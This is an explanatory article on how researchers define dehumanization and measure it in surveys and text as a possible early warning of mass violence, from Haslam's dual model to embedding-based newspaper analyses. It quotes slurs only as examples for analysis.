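# Measuring Dehumanizing Language and Images as an Early Warning of Mass Violence

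## What is dehumanization, and why is it treated as a warning sign?

Dehumanization means perceiving, describing or treating people as less than fully human. Its best-known examples come from genocides. Nazi propagandists likened Jews to rats and other vermin, and Hutu extremists in Rwanda called the Tutsi minority cockroaches before and during the 1994 genocide. The psychologist Nick Haslam's review *Dehumanization* (2006), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes the same pattern in the Balkan wars, where perpetrators likened Bosnians to vermin before and during the violence.

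Dehumanizing language appeared before several mass killings, so organizations that work to prevent genocide treat it as a warning sign. Software can now process more news and posts than any staff of analysts could read, which raises the hope of detecting the sign in time to act. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) carried out the first computational study of dehumanization they knew of, using thirty years of *New York Times* writing about LGBTQ people. However, a program can only look for what someone has defined, and existing definitions differ on which sentences count as dehumanizing.

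### Two senses of being human

Haslam argued that to say what dehumanization takes away from a person, we must first say what humanness is. People mean two things by it. Uniquely human traits, such as reason, refinement, self-control and moral sense, separate people from other animals. Human nature traits, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and individual will, are those that people regard as typical of our species or central to it, whether or not animals share them. Wings, similarly, are central to being a bird even though bats have them too. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as a trait that is uniquely human but not part of human nature, curiosity as the reverse, and imagination as both.

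Haslam and colleagues tested the distinction in three studies in which participants rated personality traits on each sense of humanness. Across traits, the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If humanness has two separate parts, people can deny others either one, so Haslam's "dual model" has two forms of dehumanization.

Animalistic dehumanization denies people uniquely human traits or likens them to animals. "The northerners live by appetite and have never learned right from wrong" does this to an imaginary group without mentioning an animal. Mechanistic dehumanization denies people human nature and likens them to objects or machines, as in "One northerner is as good as another; they do the work and feel nothing." According to Haslam, the animalistic form usually comes with disgust or contempt, and the speaker sees the target as inferior. The mechanistic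 form comes with indifference, and the speaker sees the target as distant. Most examples of the animalistic form come from ethnic conflict, while most examples of the mechanistic form come from medicine and technology. A speaker can dehumanize the same group in both ways at once.

Under the model, dehumanization is also much more ordinary than the genocide cases suggest. In one experiment, Loughnan and Haslam found that participants implicitly associated artists with animals and businesspeople with automata. Undergraduates credited themselves with more human nature than the average student. Nobody expects mass violence to follow from such perceptions, so a detector that treated every dehumanizing portrayal, in Haslam's broad sense, as a danger signal would constantly raise false alarms.

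### Quieter forms, and the denial of minds

A subtle form of dehumanization is called infrahumanization. Leyens and colleagues, the social psychologists who introduced the idea, relied on a distinction between emotions that people think animals share, such as fear and pleasure, and "secondary" emotions that people think only humans have, such as guilt and nostalgia. They found that people attribute more secondary emotions to their own group than to other groups. Because this is true of unpleasant secondary emotions as well as pleasant ones, Haslam argues that it cannot be simple favoritism. The effect also appears between groups that are not in conflict.

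Researchers also study how much of a mind people see in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) traces this work to a 2007 study in which Heather Gray and colleagues found that judgments about minds vary along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and pursue goals) and experience (the capacity to feel). People see humans as having more agency than animals and more experience than objects, so someone who denies that a group has agency places it closer to animals, and someone who denies that it has experience places it closer to objects. Both are called mind denial.

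The Gray model only loosely matches the dual model because the two define "agency" differently. Haslam counts individual agency, meaning a will of one's own, among the human nature traits, so denying it is mechanistic dehumanization. In the Gray model, denying agency makes people animal-like. Mendelsohn and colleagues use a third scheme, in which agency includes the ability to feel pain and emotion, which the Gray model counts as experience. A program that reports "denial of agency" may therefore be measuring any of these three things, and a reader has to check which.

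Dehumanization also varies in how openly people express it. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, call it blatant if an ordinary observer would readily recognize that the speaker sees the target as less than fully human. "The northerners are rats" is blatant, while "Northerners don't get homesick the way we do" is subtle. Psychologists use "explicit" and "implicit" to describe something else, whether the person is aware of making the judgment. In some of the datasets that computer scientists use, however, these words mean "blatant" and "subtle".

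Theorists still disagree about whether dehumanization comes in degrees. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, hold that it does, and that a person can grant a group some human qualities and still see it as less human than others. They add that dehumanization does not have to be literal to be real. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith holds that it is all or nothing, because it consists in attributing a subhuman essence to someone, and an essence cannot be partly present. His more damaging objection is that, in the central historical case, Nazi ideologues regarded Jews as intelligent, rational and highly competent, and also as demonic. A measure that looked only for denials of intelligence or of the ability to plan would score much of that propaganda as humanizing. Defenders of the psychological models reply that people can recognize one human quality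 and deny another, and that the Nazis denied Jews' moral character. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means a usable measure has to cover perceptions of moral character as well as of mental abilities.

### How it differs from hate speech

Hate speech is a broader and more familiar category than dehumanization, and most automated moderation targets it. It has no universal legal definition, but the working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people on the basis of religion, ethnicity, nationality or another identity.

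Many hateful sentences are not dehumanizing. "I hate the northerners; they know they are robbing us and they should be ashamed" attacks a group but implies that its members have knowledge, choice and a capacity for shame. "The northerners are strong, cheerful workers who hardly feel pain" is dehumanizing, yet it contains no insult and might pass for praise. Defenders of slavery in the nineteenth century made nearly this claim about enslaved people. A filter that searches for abuse would probably catch the sentence about robbery and miss the one about pain. People confuse hateful and dehumanizing language because some sentences, such as "The northerners are rats", are both.

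*A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, 2024) distinguishes hate speech, the part of hateful content that anyone can observe, from dehumanization, the attitude beneath some of it. This is a fair account of the psychology, but it makes dehumanization hard to measure because a computer sees only the observable part. It can record that a writer used the word "vermin", but we have to infer whether the writer believes the description or is using the strongest available insult.

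### Where the idea of a warning comes from

In the 1970s the social psychologist Herbert Kelman tried to explain why ordinary people take part in massacres sanctioned by an authority. He argued that hostility leads to violence indirectly. Most people hesitate to harm someone they see as having identity, meaning that the person is an individual able to make choices, and community, meaning that the person belongs to a network of people who care for one another. Dehumanization stops people from seeing these qualities in others, which removes the usual restraint against harming them.

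Albert Bandura gave a similar account that focused on individual conscience. He argued that people normally refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. They can switch off this self-condemnation in several ways, including using sanitized language, passing responsibility to someone else, blaming the victim and seeing the victim as subhuman. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and colleagues, participants were especially harsh toward people whom the experimenters had presented as lacking human qualities.

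Both theories imply that dehumanization comes before the killing, because it loosens the restraint against it. An observer who noticed it would then have some warning of what might follow. Gregory Stanton, the founder of Genocide Watch, made this idea into a policy tool. Stanton's *Ten Stages of Genocide* lists classification, symbolization, discrimination, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, persecution, extermination and denial. At the fourth stage, in the wording that the Perpetrator Studies Network (2023) quotes, the dominant group compares its victims to "animals, vermin, insects or diseases". Stanton's explanation of why this matters is close to Kelman's. He says that dehumanization overcomes "the normal human revulsion against murder".

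Stanton warns against reading the list as a timeline, although it places four stages between dehumanization and extermination. He writes that the processes usually operate at the same time, and he regrets having called them stages. The order is logical, in that a society cannot discriminate against a group that it has not first classified, and he compares it to a set of nested Russian dolls. Genocide Watch's map, which it last updated in August 2026, shows which of the ten processes its analysts currently observe in each country, but does not estimate how much time is left before extermination.

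The United Nations has its own checklist, the 2014 Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes. D'Alessandra and Gildea, two Oxford researchers, argue that new technology may be a reason to revise it. The Framework lists fourteen risk factors, each with its own indicators. Under the factor that covers enabling circumstances and preparatory action, one indicator is "Increased inflammatory rhetoric, propaganda campaigns or hate speech" against protected groups. This indicator covers hate speech in general, so an analyst could tick it without finding any dehumanization. It also requires an increase over time, which an analyst can't establish from a single post.

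UN officials have linked the two ideas more closely in speeches. Adama Dieng, then the UN's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, said in 2014 that the Holocaust did not begin with the gas chambers: "It started with the dehumanization of a specific group of persons." In June 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres put hate speech first and dehumanization after it, as Global Issues' *Hate speech is ‘first step down the path of dehumanisation’* (2026) reported. Engelmann instead treats dehumanization as an attitude that underlies the speech. Anyone building an early warning system has to decide which comes first.

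### Causing, accompanying, predicting

People who call dehumanization a warning sign often fail to distinguish three claims: that it causes violence, that it accompanies violence, and that it appears early enough to predict violence. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two.

Psychologists have tested the causal claim the most. Landry and colleagues pooled existing studies with more than 128,000 participants and found that blatant dehumanization is associated with support for violence, even after accounting for dislike. Their own experiment suggests that it can also increase that support. They measured whether people endorsed violence, not whether they took part in it.

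The claim that dehumanization accompanies genocide is much less controversial. The Perpetrator Studies Network's entry on *The Many Roles of Dehumanization in Genocide* (2023) quotes Haslam's conclusion, from a 2020 chapter, that dehumanization is "woven through the fabric of genocide" and is more than a step on the way there. The sociologist Aliza Luft argues that participants in genocide often begin by seeing their victims as fully human, and that dehumanization becomes more common as they get used to killing. If this is the usual order, a surge in dehumanizing talk among perpetrators would indicate that the killing had already started.

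Dehumanizing language could help predict mass violence even if the skeptics are right that it merely expresses hatred, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. It could also be a real cause but a useless signal, for instance if it stayed at a steady level for decades in many countries and only a few of them ever saw mass killing. According to a United States Holocaust Memorial Museum seminar report, which cites the Holocaust, Rwanda and Srebrenica, genocide is "often preceded and accompanied by widespread hate speech". That phrase combines a claim about what happens before genocide with one about what happens during it. Because all three cases ended in genocide, they cannot show how often such speech spread without genocide following.

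Mass violence can also occur where dehumanizing language is rare. The political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard points out that British and American policymakers in the Second World War held Germans in contempt but rarely denied their humanity, and still bombed German cities.

### The measuring terms

Researchers measure dehumanization in text at two levels. Corpus-level measures score how a whole body of text, such as a year of a newspaper, portrays a target group. Post-level classification labels an individual text as dehumanizing or not.

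The simplest corpus-level tool is a lexicon, a list of words that often carry scores. Mendelsohn and colleagues used one that rates 20,000 words from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant), with "nightmare" near the bottom and "love" near the top, and averaged the ratings in each paragraph about the group they studied. A word embedding replaces the rating with a vector, a long list of numbers that a program learns from the text, so that words from similar contexts end up close together. Cosine similarity measures that closeness as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means no association. If the vector for a group's name moves toward the vectors for "rat" and "parasite" from one decade's newspapers to the next, the association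 between them has grown.

Classifiers that label individual posts need a different kind of score. Suppose a collection contains 160 dehumanizing posts, and a classifier flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.80. Its recall, the share of dehumanizing posts that it flags, is 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50), or about 0.62, which is closer to the lower figure than a plain average would be.

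"Truly dehumanizing" here means that human annotators gave an item that label, and annotators disagree. Researchers usually report their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction for chance matters most when the thing being labeled is rare. For example, if two annotators each mark a tenth of the posts as dehumanizing and agree on 90 percent of all posts, their alpha is only about 0.44, because they would agree on 82 percent by chance.

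## How do psychologists measure dehumanization, and can their scales be applied to text?

Psychologists measure dehumanization by asking people to rate groups and comparing the ratings. Some questions are blunt, such as how "evolved" a group is, while others are so indirect that participants are unlikely to guess their purpose. Researchers who score text have borrowed both kinds, since a scale already used with people seems a safer starting point than a new word list. However, the scales often give conflicting results even when people fill them in.

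### The questions psychologists ask

*The Ascent of Man* (Kteily et al., 2015) introduced what is now the most prominent measure of blatant dehumanization. Participants see a picture of human evolution as five silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. They read that "Some people seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals", then move a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to show how evolved they think the average member of each group is. The researchers subtract the target group's score from the score for the participant's own group, so 0 means that the participant rated the two groups equally, and a higher result means more dehumanization.

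In the first study, 172 Americans gave Americans an average of 91.5, Europeans 91.9, Mexican immigrants 83.7, Arabs 80.9 and Muslims 77.6. The median rating for Muslims, however, was 91. In a later sample, at least half of the participants placed Arabs no lower than Americans, so the average gap of about ten points came from the others. Another 96 Americans who saw the sliders without any instructions gave nearly the same ratings, which suggests that the instructions did not prompt people to dehumanize.

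Kteily and colleagues compared the slider with subtler scales. To measure infrahumanization, they asked participants to rate how well each of twelve emotions characterizes a group, again from 0 to 100. Six were primary emotions and six were secondary. Three of the secondary emotions were pleasant (compassion, tenderness, hope) and three were unpleasant (bitterness, regret, shame). The score is the participant's average secondary emotion rating for their own group minus their average for the target group. Someone who thinks foreigners are less emotional in general would also get a high score, so the researchers used regression to remove the part of the difference that ratings of the primary emotions could predict.

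Researchers measured the two senses of humanness in Haslam's dual model by asking participants to rate how well 19 personality traits describe each group. Eight traits made up the uniquely human index and eight the human nature index, with four (ambitious, imaginative, irresponsible and reserved) in both. Each index balanced favorable and unfavorable traits. Because "rude" and "stingy" count as uniquely human, a participant who thinks Americans are ruder than Arabs counts as dehumanizing Arabs on this index.

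In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner asked participants in online surveys to compare various human and nonhuman characters. They then used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, to identify two dimensions of perceived minds, agency and experience. Agency includes self-control. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* lists hunger, fear, pain, pride and embarrassment under experience. Researchers on infrahumanization treat embarrassment as an emotion that only humans have. Denying a group embarrassment therefore makes its members more like animals on the infrahumanization scale and more like objects on the mind perception scale.

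### How far the scales agree

Vaes and colleagues write that measures using animal or machine imagery often correlate highly with measures using human traits, and they count this as evidence that the field is measuring one thing. The data from Kteily and colleagues look different. The table gives the correlation between the Ascent score and each of the other measures in six samples.

| Who rated whom | Secondary emotions | Uniquely human traits | Human nature traits | Prejudice |
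|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on Arabs, first sample | .20 | −.08 | .30 | .57 |
| Americans on Arabs, second sample | .17 | −.01 | .12 | .44 |
| Americans on Arabs, just after the 2013 Boston bombing | .28 | .24 | .37 | not measured |
| Britons on Muslims, days after the 2013 Woolwich murder | .15 | .20 | .38 | .57 |
| Hungarians on Roma | .25 | not measured | not measured | .53 |
| Americans on the Islamic State group | .19 | not measured | not measured | .38 |

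The slider and secondary emotions never share more than 8 percent of their variation (the square of their correlation). The slider correlates much more strongly with prejudice, which the researchers mostly measured by asking how warm or cold people feel toward a group. It also correlates more strongly with other blunt questions. In the last sample, the correlation was .45 with items such as "lacking self-restraint, like animals" and .39 with items such as "mechanical and cold, like robots".

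Vaes and Orabona (2026), in *Call for unpublished data*, propose that subtle and blatant measures correlate only when people feel justified in expressing harsher views, for instance because they feel threatened. They were still collecting data in April 2026. The table loosely fits this idea, since the slider's correlations with the trait scales are highest in the two samples collected after an attack, but those samples also differ from the others in ways besides threat.

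The scales also differ in how stable they are. Kteily and colleagues asked 57 people the same questions about Arabs twice, four months apart. Ascent scores from the two rounds correlated at .60 and secondary-emotion scores at .46. Scores for human nature traits correlated at .24, and those for uniquely human traits at −.02, meaning that a person's first score on uniquely human traits did not predict the second. The sample was small, but trait measures this unstable could hardly show whether attitudes in a country were getting worse.

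Subtracting one group's rating from another's also hides which rating changed. The gap between Americans and Arabs on the slider was 10.8 points two months before the Boston bombing, 15.6 just after it and 10.1 six months later, while the subtle measures did not change significantly. Most of the increase came from people rating Americans higher rather than Arabs lower. However, the more firmly participants blamed Islamic terrorism for the attack, the lower they rated Arabs. A monitor that tracked only the gap could not tell a surge of solidarity at home from a loss of regard for the target group.

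### Counting words about minds

Agency and experience are the easiest of these ideas to apply to text, because English has plenty of words for thinking and feeling. *Language as a window into mind perception* (Shane Schweitzer and Adam Waytz, 2021) presents the Mind Perception Dictionary, a list of 326 such terms, each assigned either to agency, like "plan" and "think", or to experience, like "hurt" and "enjoy". A program counts how many of the listed terms appear in a passage and divides by the passage's total number of words.

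Suppose that a newspaper prints 2,000 words about the northerners in one year, including 40 agency terms (2.0 percent) and 30 experience terms (1.5 percent). Five years later it prints 2,500 words about them, including 50 agency terms (2.0 percent) and 20 experience terms (0.8 percent). The newspaper describes the northerners as planning and deciding as often as before, but as feeling only about half as often, which is a warning under the theory of mind denial. Measuring these shares takes a fair amount of text, because in a 100-word passage one extra verb changes the share by a full percentage point.

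The program cannot identify whose mind a word describes, so someone must first select the passages about the group. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) applied the dictionary to Nazi propaganda. They selected the passages by hand, using written rules to decide when a phrase like "international finance" meant Jews.

Counting words also misses whether a sentence attributes thoughts and feelings to a group or denies them. "They never think, never plan, and blows don't hurt them" has ten words, of which two are agency terms and one is an experience term. Its scores are 20 and 10 percent, far above the newspaper's average, although it denies the northerners nearly all the agency and experience the dictionary is meant to detect. "The northerners are rats" scores zero on both lists, and so does "The northerners live in the hills". If counting works, it is because outright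 denials are rare in a large body of text, and writers who see a group as mindless mostly stop mentioning its thoughts and feelings.

There is some evidence that language about minds reflects what people say in surveys. Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person*, preferred word embeddings to a dictionary, partly because a dictionary must either include or exclude a word like "agent", which can mean a person who acts or a chemical. They scored a large set of entities by how close each one's vector was to the vectors of twenty agency words and twenty experience words, and the resulting rankings matched those from survey participants who judged the same entities. This is encouraging for a corpus-level measure. But the study compared the average of a whole culture's writing with the average of many respondents, so it does not show that one author's text reveals what that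 author believes.

### Matching text to the wording of a scale

Other methods keep the survey items themselves and use sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a vector, as word embeddings do for a word. A program can then compute the cosine similarity between a post and a questionnaire item.

Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, used items from published scales to search for dehumanizing posts on Twitter and Reddit. They turned the items into templates such as "[TARGETS] are childish in their decision making" and filled the slot with the names of groups. They then compared every post with every template using three embedding models and kept the closest 0.5 percent for each model, about 380,000 posts. A match only makes a post a candidate, and human annotators then decide whether it is dehumanizing.

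The psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues developed contextualized construct representation, which scores a paragraph by its average cosine similarity to the items in a questionnaire. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) applied it to classical Chinese writing, whose writers nobody can survey. After further training on Chinese texts, the method did better on every test than one that compared each paragraph with a dictionary. The questionnaires covered traits such as individualism and collectivism. To measure dehumanization the same way, a researcher would replace their items with ones such as "lacking self-restraint, like animals".

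A sentence with high similarity to a scale item does not always agree with it. *What Reaches Expert Review* (2026) points out that a sentence can lie close to a target because it names the idea, describes behavior typical of it, or merely shares its general tone of approval or disapproval. This is a serious flaw when measuring dehumanization, because a furious complaint that fully recognizes its target's humanity may resemble the items more closely than a calm denial of someone's feelings. Raw values also depend on the embedding model, so a similarity of 0.5 in one model is not equivalent to 0.5 in another.

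One remedy is to add sentences with the opposite meaning. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) paired each questionnaire item with five sentences that agree with it and five that oppose it, then subtracted the average similarity to the opposing sentences from the average similarity to the agreeing ones. For example, a post reading "Northerners can't be trusted to run their own town" might score 0.55 against the item about childish decisions and 0.43 against an opposing sentence about mature judgment. A dry report of a northern town's budget vote might score 0.48 and 0.47. The two texts score similarly on the item alone, but after subtraction the post scores 0.12 and the report 0.01.

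Psychologists usually check that the items of a scale go together, meaning that people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Text scores can pass this test just because the items are similar to each other, as *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) derives. Let **e** be the vector of a text and **a**₁ and **a**₂ the vectors of two items, each of length 1. The text's scores on the items are **a**₁·**e** and **a**₂·**e**. If texts vary equally in every direction, with variance σ², then the covariance of the two scores is σ²(**a**₁·**a**₂), and their correlation is exactly **a**₁·**a**₂, the cosine similarity of the items, which does not depend on the writers' attitudes. Real texts do not vary equally in every direction, so this is a limiting case. Still, a researcher who found that "childish", "coarse" and "irrational" rose and fell together across a million posts might have learned only that the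 questionnaire's phrases resemble each other. Better evidence has to come from another source, such as human judgments of the same posts.

None of this uses the slider, which was the most stable measure in Kteily and colleagues' comparison. The slider is a picture with one question, so it has almost no wording to match against a text. Trait ratings are easy to turn into sentences, but they were the least stable measure. Blunt verbal items like the one about self-restraint are probably the best compromise, since they are already sentences and agree reasonably well with the slider.

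### Asking annotators instead

Researchers can also keep the survey but give it to annotators, who answer it about a text. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and colleagues released in 2022, annotators read online comments and answered several survey questions about each one. According to Assenmacher and colleagues, one question asked for a dehumanization rating from 0 to 4.

Some annotators give high marks readily and others hardly ever do. The corpus handles this with Rasch scaling, named for the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who worked on school tests. A pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty, and the model estimates both from the full set of answers. Here the comment takes the pupil's place, and its "ability" is how hateful it is. In a simplified version with yes-or-no answers,

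log(P(yes) / P(no)) = *h* + *s* − *d*,

where *h* is how hateful the comment is, *s* is the annotator's severity, and *d* is how extreme a comment has to be before people say yes to that question. Let *h* be 1 and *d* be 1.5. A severe annotator with *s* = 1 says yes with probability 0.62, and a lenient one with *s* = −1 does so with probability 0.18. Since each annotator rates many comments, the model can estimate severity and allow for it when it places a comment on the scale. For ratings from 0 to 4 the same formula governs each step from one mark to the next, with an added threshold for each step.

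Assenmacher and colleagues count 2,476 clear cases of dehumanization in the corpus, defined as comments with an average rating of 3 or more. This plain average loses the adjustment for how severe each comment's raters were.

A deeper difficulty is that the model places all comments on a single scale from mild to hateful, with dehumanization as one point on it. Under this model, a comment that people rate as dehumanizing should also be insulting. "The northerners are strong, cheerful workers who hardly feel pain" is dehumanizing without being insulting, so the model can only treat the annotators' answers to it as noise. Most of the dehumanization in the corpus is explicit and animalistic.

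### What people believe and what they publish

Study participants who move the Ascent slider report their own views in private and all answer the same question, but none of this is true of people who post online.

A post may contain another person's words. Assenmacher and colleagues excluded quotes and retweets from their dataset, which removes the simplest cases. But a post saying "The minister called northerners vermin, and nobody in parliament objected" would pass that filter because it is original writing, and a program that matches words or meanings would probably rank it near the top.

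Text also leaves out the opinions of people who don't post. At least half of the Americans in one of Kteily and colleagues' samples rated Arabs equal to Americans or higher, which reduced the average gap between the two groups' ratings. People with that opinion have little reason to write a post about it, whereas someone who despises Arabs may write fifty. A corpus-level score could rise because opinion has hardened, because moderate people left the platform, or because a few accounts posted more.

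Ash and colleagues note that survey participants may give the answers they think are socially acceptable, and argue that large collections of text can reveal attitudes people would not admit to in a questionnaire. Text is also available from periods when nobody ran surveys (their collection begins in the 1820s). But writers face social pressure too, propagandists write to influence their readers, and censored newspapers print what the censor permits.

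The writer's private belief may matter less for early warning than it does in psychology. In three experiments, *Anti‐social learning* found that readers ascribed different personality traits to members of an out-group depending on whether the text they had read about other members mentioned thoughts and feelings, regardless of the story the text told. If so, a propagandist who privately regards the target group as fully human could still change how an audience sees it, which is a good reason to measure published language directly. The best check on a text measure would be a survey of readers before and after they read the material. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus comes closest to this, but its annotators judged how dehumanizing a comment was and were not asked whether reading it had changed their own view of the group.

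## How do word lists and word vectors score a whole body of text?

Mendelsohn and colleagues started from four components of dehumanization in the psychological literature, rather than from questionnaire items: negative evaluation of a group, denial of its agency, moral disgust toward it, and comparison with vermin. They asked how each component would affect a writer's choice of words and arrived at seven measures.

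| Component | From rated words | From verbs | From word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Average pleasantness of paragraphs that mention the group | Attitude toward the group that the verb implies | Pleasantness of the 500 words nearest to the group's label |
| Denial of agency | none | Share of verbs that put the group in control | Dominance of the 500 nearest words |
| Moral disgust | none | none | Cosine similarity to a disgust vector |
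| Vermin metaphor | none | none | Cosine similarity to a vermin vector |

All seven measures score a whole corpus. Each produces one number for a group's label in a given period, which is hard to interpret without another group or period to compare it with.

### Rated words and verbs

The simplest measure averages the pleasantness, or valence, of the words in a paragraph. The lexicon that supplies the ratings is biased. Its human raters gave "gay" 0.388 and "homosexual" 0.333, compared with 0.561 for "heterosexual" and 0.646 for "person", so a paragraph would have scored lower just for mentioning gay people. Mendelsohn and colleagues removed the group labels before averaging.

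A paragraph's average depends heavily on its topic. Words like "marriage" and "mother" have high ratings, so a 2003 report that only two of seven politicians at an event clearly supported gay marriage scored 0.777. A 1991 report that someone pleaded guilty to fatally stabbing a gay man scored 0.364, although nothing in it suggests that the reporter thought badly of the victim.

Connotation frames, a lexicon of about 900 English verbs, deal with part of this problem. Each verb has one score for the attitude that a writer implies toward its subject and another for the attitude toward its object. For "attack", the scores are −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the person attacked. A program parses each sentence to find the subject, verb and object, then looks up the verb's scores. If a newspaper prints "Northerners attacked the mayor" and "Soldiers attacked the northerners", the northerners get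 −0.6 from the first sentence and 0.23 from the second, an average of about −0.19.

This method is more precise than averaging a paragraph, but it discards most of the text, because a sentence counts only if the group's label belongs to the subject or object of a listed verb. The *New York Times* had only 39 such cases for "homosexual" in 2015. The method also ignores negation and irony. One article reported that opponents of same-sex marriage had never managed to prove that it harmed them. The program extracted "gay marriage harmed them" and assigned −0.87, the lowest score in the lexicon. A joke about a politician who thought that gay soldiers could strengthen Al Qaeda scored +0.70, because writers who use "strengthen" usually approve of its subject.

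A separate lexicon for denial of agency marks whether each of nearly 2,000 verbs implies that its subject is in control. For example, searching for work implies high agency, while waiting for it implies low agency. The group's score is the share of listed verbs with the group as their subject that imply control. If northerners are the subject of 50 listed verbs and 30 of those imply control, the score is 0.60.

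A low agency score is meant to indicate dehumanization, but "attack" is one of the high-agency verbs. Propaganda that accuses the northerners of attacking decent people would therefore raise their agency score, and the change would be scored as humanizing. Smith's point about Nazi propaganda, which portrayed Jews as highly competent, applies here. A monitor that used this measure alone could mistake a campaign of accusations for an improvement.

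### Nearest words and concept vectors

The other four measures use word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words near it, here up to ten words away. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained it on the whole newspaper archive, then trained a separate model for each year, starting from the full-archive model. For each group, they combined the forms of a label, such as "gay" and "gays", into one vector, giving more weight to the more frequent form.

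Two measures use the 500 words whose vectors lie nearest to the label's. One averages the words' pleasantness ratings, and the other averages their dominance ratings, which are near the top of the scale for "powerful" and "leadership" and near the bottom for "frail" and "penniless." Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that dominance is closer to power over others than to control over oneself, so it is only a stand-in for agency.

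The last two measures compare the label with a concept. To represent vermin, the researchers averaged the vectors of "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches", "termites" and a few similar words, again weighting by frequency. They left out the singular "mouse" and "flea" because those words usually meant something else in the newspaper (presumably computer mice and flea markets). The vector for moral disgust came from a psychologists' word list that includes "disgust", "sin" and "pervert". The association between a group's vector **g** and a concept's vector **v** is then their cosine similarity:

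cos(**g**, **v**) = (**g** · **v**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Here ‖**g**‖ and ‖**v**‖ are the vectors' lengths.

Real vectors have a hundred or more entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the northerners' vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the vermin vector is (0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The southerners, a comparison group, have the vector (1, 0) and score 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60. No fixed value marks the point where a metaphor begins, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that anyone compares southerners with rats. The result is that the northerners score 0.36 higher than the southerners. Mendelsohn and colleagues report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so their charts would show the northerners at 0.04 and the southerners at 0.40, with higher numbers meaning a weaker association with vermin.

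Because a word's vector depends on the words that appear near it, the measure can pick up indirect comparisons. If a newspaper uses "scurry" and "swarm" for both northerners and rats, the vectors for "northerners" and "rats" should move closer together even if the paper never calls northerners rats. However, a sympathetic series about northerners living in rat-infested housing could have the same effect.

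### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Mendelsohn and colleagues applied the measures to a newspaper's news and opinion articles from 1986 to 2015, which contained 93,977 paragraphs mentioning LGBTQ people. They used "American" as a comparison label to check that changes in the language about LGBTQ people did not simply reflect changes in how the newspaper wrote about everyone.

Most of the measures improved, but the results for agency were mixed. Paragraphs about LGBTQ people became more pleasant, the attitudes implied by verbs became more favorable, and LGBTQ labels moved away from disgust and vermin. The dominance of neighboring words rose for the labels taken together, but the share of high-agency verbs fell, as it did for "American".

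The word "homosexual" appeared in less pleasant paragraphs than "gay", with verbs that implied a worse attitude and a smaller share of high-agency verbs. Its vector was also closer to those for disgust and vermin. The gap between the two words widened on several measures. Writers' implied attitude toward "homosexual" worsened over the thirty years, and after 2000 the word moved closer to disgust. In 2015, the nearest words to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "adultery".

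Part of this divergence probably comes from the newspaper's own style rules. It began using "gay" outside quotations in 1987. By 2013 it was limiting "homosexual" to references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and to quotations and paraphrases. As everyday uses moved to "gay", the older word remained in clinical contexts and in the speech of people who disapproved. The contrast between the words is still real, because "homosexual" had come to carry those associations. In a survey experiment that Mendelsohn and colleagues describe, respondents showed less support for "homosexual rights" than for "gay and lesbian rights". But someone who tracked only "homosexual" would have concluded that the newspaper was increasingly dehumanizing gay people, when its writing about them was improving overall.

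Events can distort the scores in a similar way. The words nearest to "gay" were unusually unpleasant in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming. They were unpleasant again in 2014, when the newspaper was covering anti-gay laws in Uganda and Russia. In both years the scores fell partly because journalists were reporting cruelty to gay people. A falling score used as an early warning may therefore reflect violence that has already begun.

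The researchers also asked people to check the four vector measures. For each measure, they selected 120 paragraphs, half from the most dehumanizing end of the scale and half from the least, and paid three workers to rate each paragraph. The ratings matched the measures for pleasantness, disgust and vermin, but not for dominance, where the two ends received similar ratings (*p* = .19). The match was closest when the workers judged the views of people mentioned in the paragraph, and weakest when they judged the author's own views. The scores therefore reflect the attitudes a newspaper reports more than those its journalists hold. The test used only extreme paragraphs and did not check the yearly scores for each label, which the main findings depend on.

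### The trouble with rare words

"Homosexual" had also become much rarer than "gay", appearing in 208 paragraphs in 2014 against 3,669. Rarity alone can shift a word's vector. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) showed that the gender bias measured from word vectors depends on how often a word occurs. The dependence remained after the researchers shuffled the words of the corpus at random, which removes any real association.

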